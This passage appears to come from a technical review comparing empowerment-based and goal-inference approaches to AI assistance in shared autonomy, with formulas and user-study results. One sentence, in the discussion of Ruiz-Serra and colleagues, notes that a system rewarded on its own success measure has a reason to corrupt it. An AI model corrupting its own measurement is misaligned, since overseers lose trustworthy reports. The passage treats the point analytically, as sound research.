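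A floor at the human's current empowerment would not have prevented the failure on the 5×5 board either, because sliding the eastern block onto the goal raised the trapped human's one-step empowerment from 0 to 1 bit. Once the human was waiting below the covered goal with 2 bits, a floor of 2.32 bits would have forced the assistant to clear the goal. But a human in a corner can have at most 1.58 bits, so that floor could not be met there.

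A floor in bits also requires accurate empowerment values, whereas a weighted sum needs only the differences between actions. AvE's variance proxy isn't in bits, and ESR's reward contains an unknown constant. Setting the floor relative to doing nothing would at least cancel the constant.

Useless control can satisfy a floor as easily as it can inflate a sum. In the example with four rooms and seven switches, a human who can flip one switch or none at each of three steps has $3 \times \log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment, even though every room is blocked. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest measuring how often people get what they want instead. If $P$ is how often people attain the goal they pursue and $K$ is how often they would by chance, the outcomes must reveal at least

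$$P \log_2\frac{P}{K} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K}$$

bits about people's goals, provided $P$ is at least $K$. With $K = 25\%$, this equals the earlier floor for four equally likely goals, and it falls from 1.37 bits to 0.40 if people succeed 60% of the time instead of 90%. A designer can estimate both rates from records of a system in use, as long as the records show what people wanted and whether they got it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this figure for monitoring a system, not for training it, because a system rewarded on its own measurement has a reason to corrupt it.

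### Weighting each goal's attainability by its probability

Heitzig and Potham also sketch a middle ground between their robot and a goal-inference assistant. They suggest weighting the attainability of each goal in their measure of power by a probability that the robot updates as it watches the person:

$$W_b(s) = \log_2 \sum_g b(g)\, V(s,g)^\zeta.$$

The robot keeps every goal attainable while the probabilities stay even, and helps with a single goal if they concentrate on it. The designer can choose behaviour in between by adjusting how fast the robot learns, for instance by raising each likelihood to a power $\kappa$. One step east raises the eastern goal's probability from 0.5 to 0.875 with ordinary updating ($\kappa = 1$), but only to 0.73 with $\kappa = 0.5$. The robot can also let its probabilities drift back towards even, which makes sense if people change their minds.

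This version needs no exchange rate and gives no credit for useless switches. But it loses the main advantage of empowerment, because it gives no weight to goals that aren't on the list, and the robot has no reason to uncover them. Heitzig and Potham propose it as future work and have not tested it.

A goal-inference assistant could protect unlisted goals without any empowerment term by reserving some probability for them. Suppose it spreads a reserve of $\varepsilon$ evenly over 16 unlisted cells, and that clearing the alcove opens 8 of them. The move is worthwhile when $\varepsilon/2 > 0.02(1-\varepsilon)$, so a reserve of 4% is enough. On the open floor, where the move uncovers only one of the 16, the reserve has to be about 24%, though it could start lower if the assistant treated the human's waiting as evidence that the goal was covered. A hybrid would have to beat this assistant to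 show that empowerment adds something.

### Tested assistants that allow for uncertainty

Researchers have tested several other ways to deal with an uncertain goal in shared autonomy, none of which uses empowerment. The standard method averages the robot's best actions for all the goals and mixes the result with the user's command, as in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026):

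$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{user}} + \alpha \sum_g b(g)\,\pi_g(s).$$

The robot's share, $\alpha$, depends on its confidence, and $\pi_g(s)$ is its action for goal $g$. Averaging these actions across goals can cancel them out. If one likely goal is on the left and an equally likely one is on the right, the robot contributes no movement, which slows the user down.

The 2024 copilot by McMahan and colleagues replaces the pilot's action only if its own action has a higher expected return for every possible goal, rather than on average. With nine landing sites, it would not use an action that is better for eight and worse for one. The copilot doesn't need probabilities for the goals, but it needs a program that can evaluate actions for any goal, and a single implausible goal can block useful help. McMahan and colleagues suggest that a later version could drop unlikely goals.

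In a task where a simulated arm reaches for targets, a noisy simulated pilot hit 1.6 targets per minute alone and 3.3 with this copilot. The pilot still hit 2.9 per minute when the copilot had to use nearby positions as stand-ins for the real goals. With a copilot that modified every action, the pilot hit none, perhaps because that copilot couldn't infer the exact target.

Eight people then played Lunar Lander with joysticks, 90 games in each condition. They landed at the right site in 14.0% of games when flying alone, 68.2% with the always-active copilot and 91.7% with the one that intervened selectively. These rates aren't comparable with the 33% for the empowerment bonus, because the controls, landing sites and training all differed. But the selective copilot did give some similar help. In examples with simulated pilots, it stopped the craft from tipping over and softened a landing, which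 is useful wherever the pilot wants to land.

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, take a more gradual approach. Their method, BRACE, gives all its goal probabilities to a neural network that sets the level of help. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best level falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and increases as obstacles leave less room for error. Twelve people used a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target, with these results:

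| Type of help | Success rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| User sets the level of help | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Copilot based on the 2018 Lunar Lander design | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| Selective copilot by McMahan and colleagues | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

The paper's reported gain of 36.3% over no help is a relative increase, equal to 26.2 percentage points. On average, BRACE supplied 28% of the control at the start of a trial and 74% once the goal was clearer. In a separate test, replacing its goal probabilities with equal ones raised the mean time from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds, so the probabilities were useful. When a simulated arm had to place a cube in one of three similar bins, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for the 2018 design and 68% for the selective copilot.

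In the proof, the assistant grows more certain only by assigning more probability to the true goal. The proof doesn't cover an assistant that becomes certain of a wrong goal, which would then help more when it should help less. Giving less help is also the wrong response to uncertainty when someone is shut in by blocks, because they need help most when their goal is hardest to infer. An empowerment term could change the kind of help instead of reducing the amount.

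The September 2026 method by Fu and colleagues handles missing goals by revising the list of goals as the user works. A language model uses a description of the scene to propose goals repeatedly, such as opening the oven, until no more than one proposal in 20 has appeared only once. The robot updates the probability of each goal from the user's joystick movements. The robot helps only when one goal's probability exceeds 0.8, and it supplies only 10% of the movement, so the user can always override it. If the user's movements point away from those required for every listed goal, the robot stops helping and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals.

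Twelve people used the method to do tabletop tasks with a real robot arm. When the robot had no prepared skills for a task, every participant succeeded by the third attempt, compared with about 67% for a rival system that took the goal as a spoken instruction. Success rates and completion times were similar to those with plain joystick control, but people spent a smaller share of the time operating the joystick. Eleven of the 12 preferred this method to the three alternatives, and the other preferred the plain joystick.
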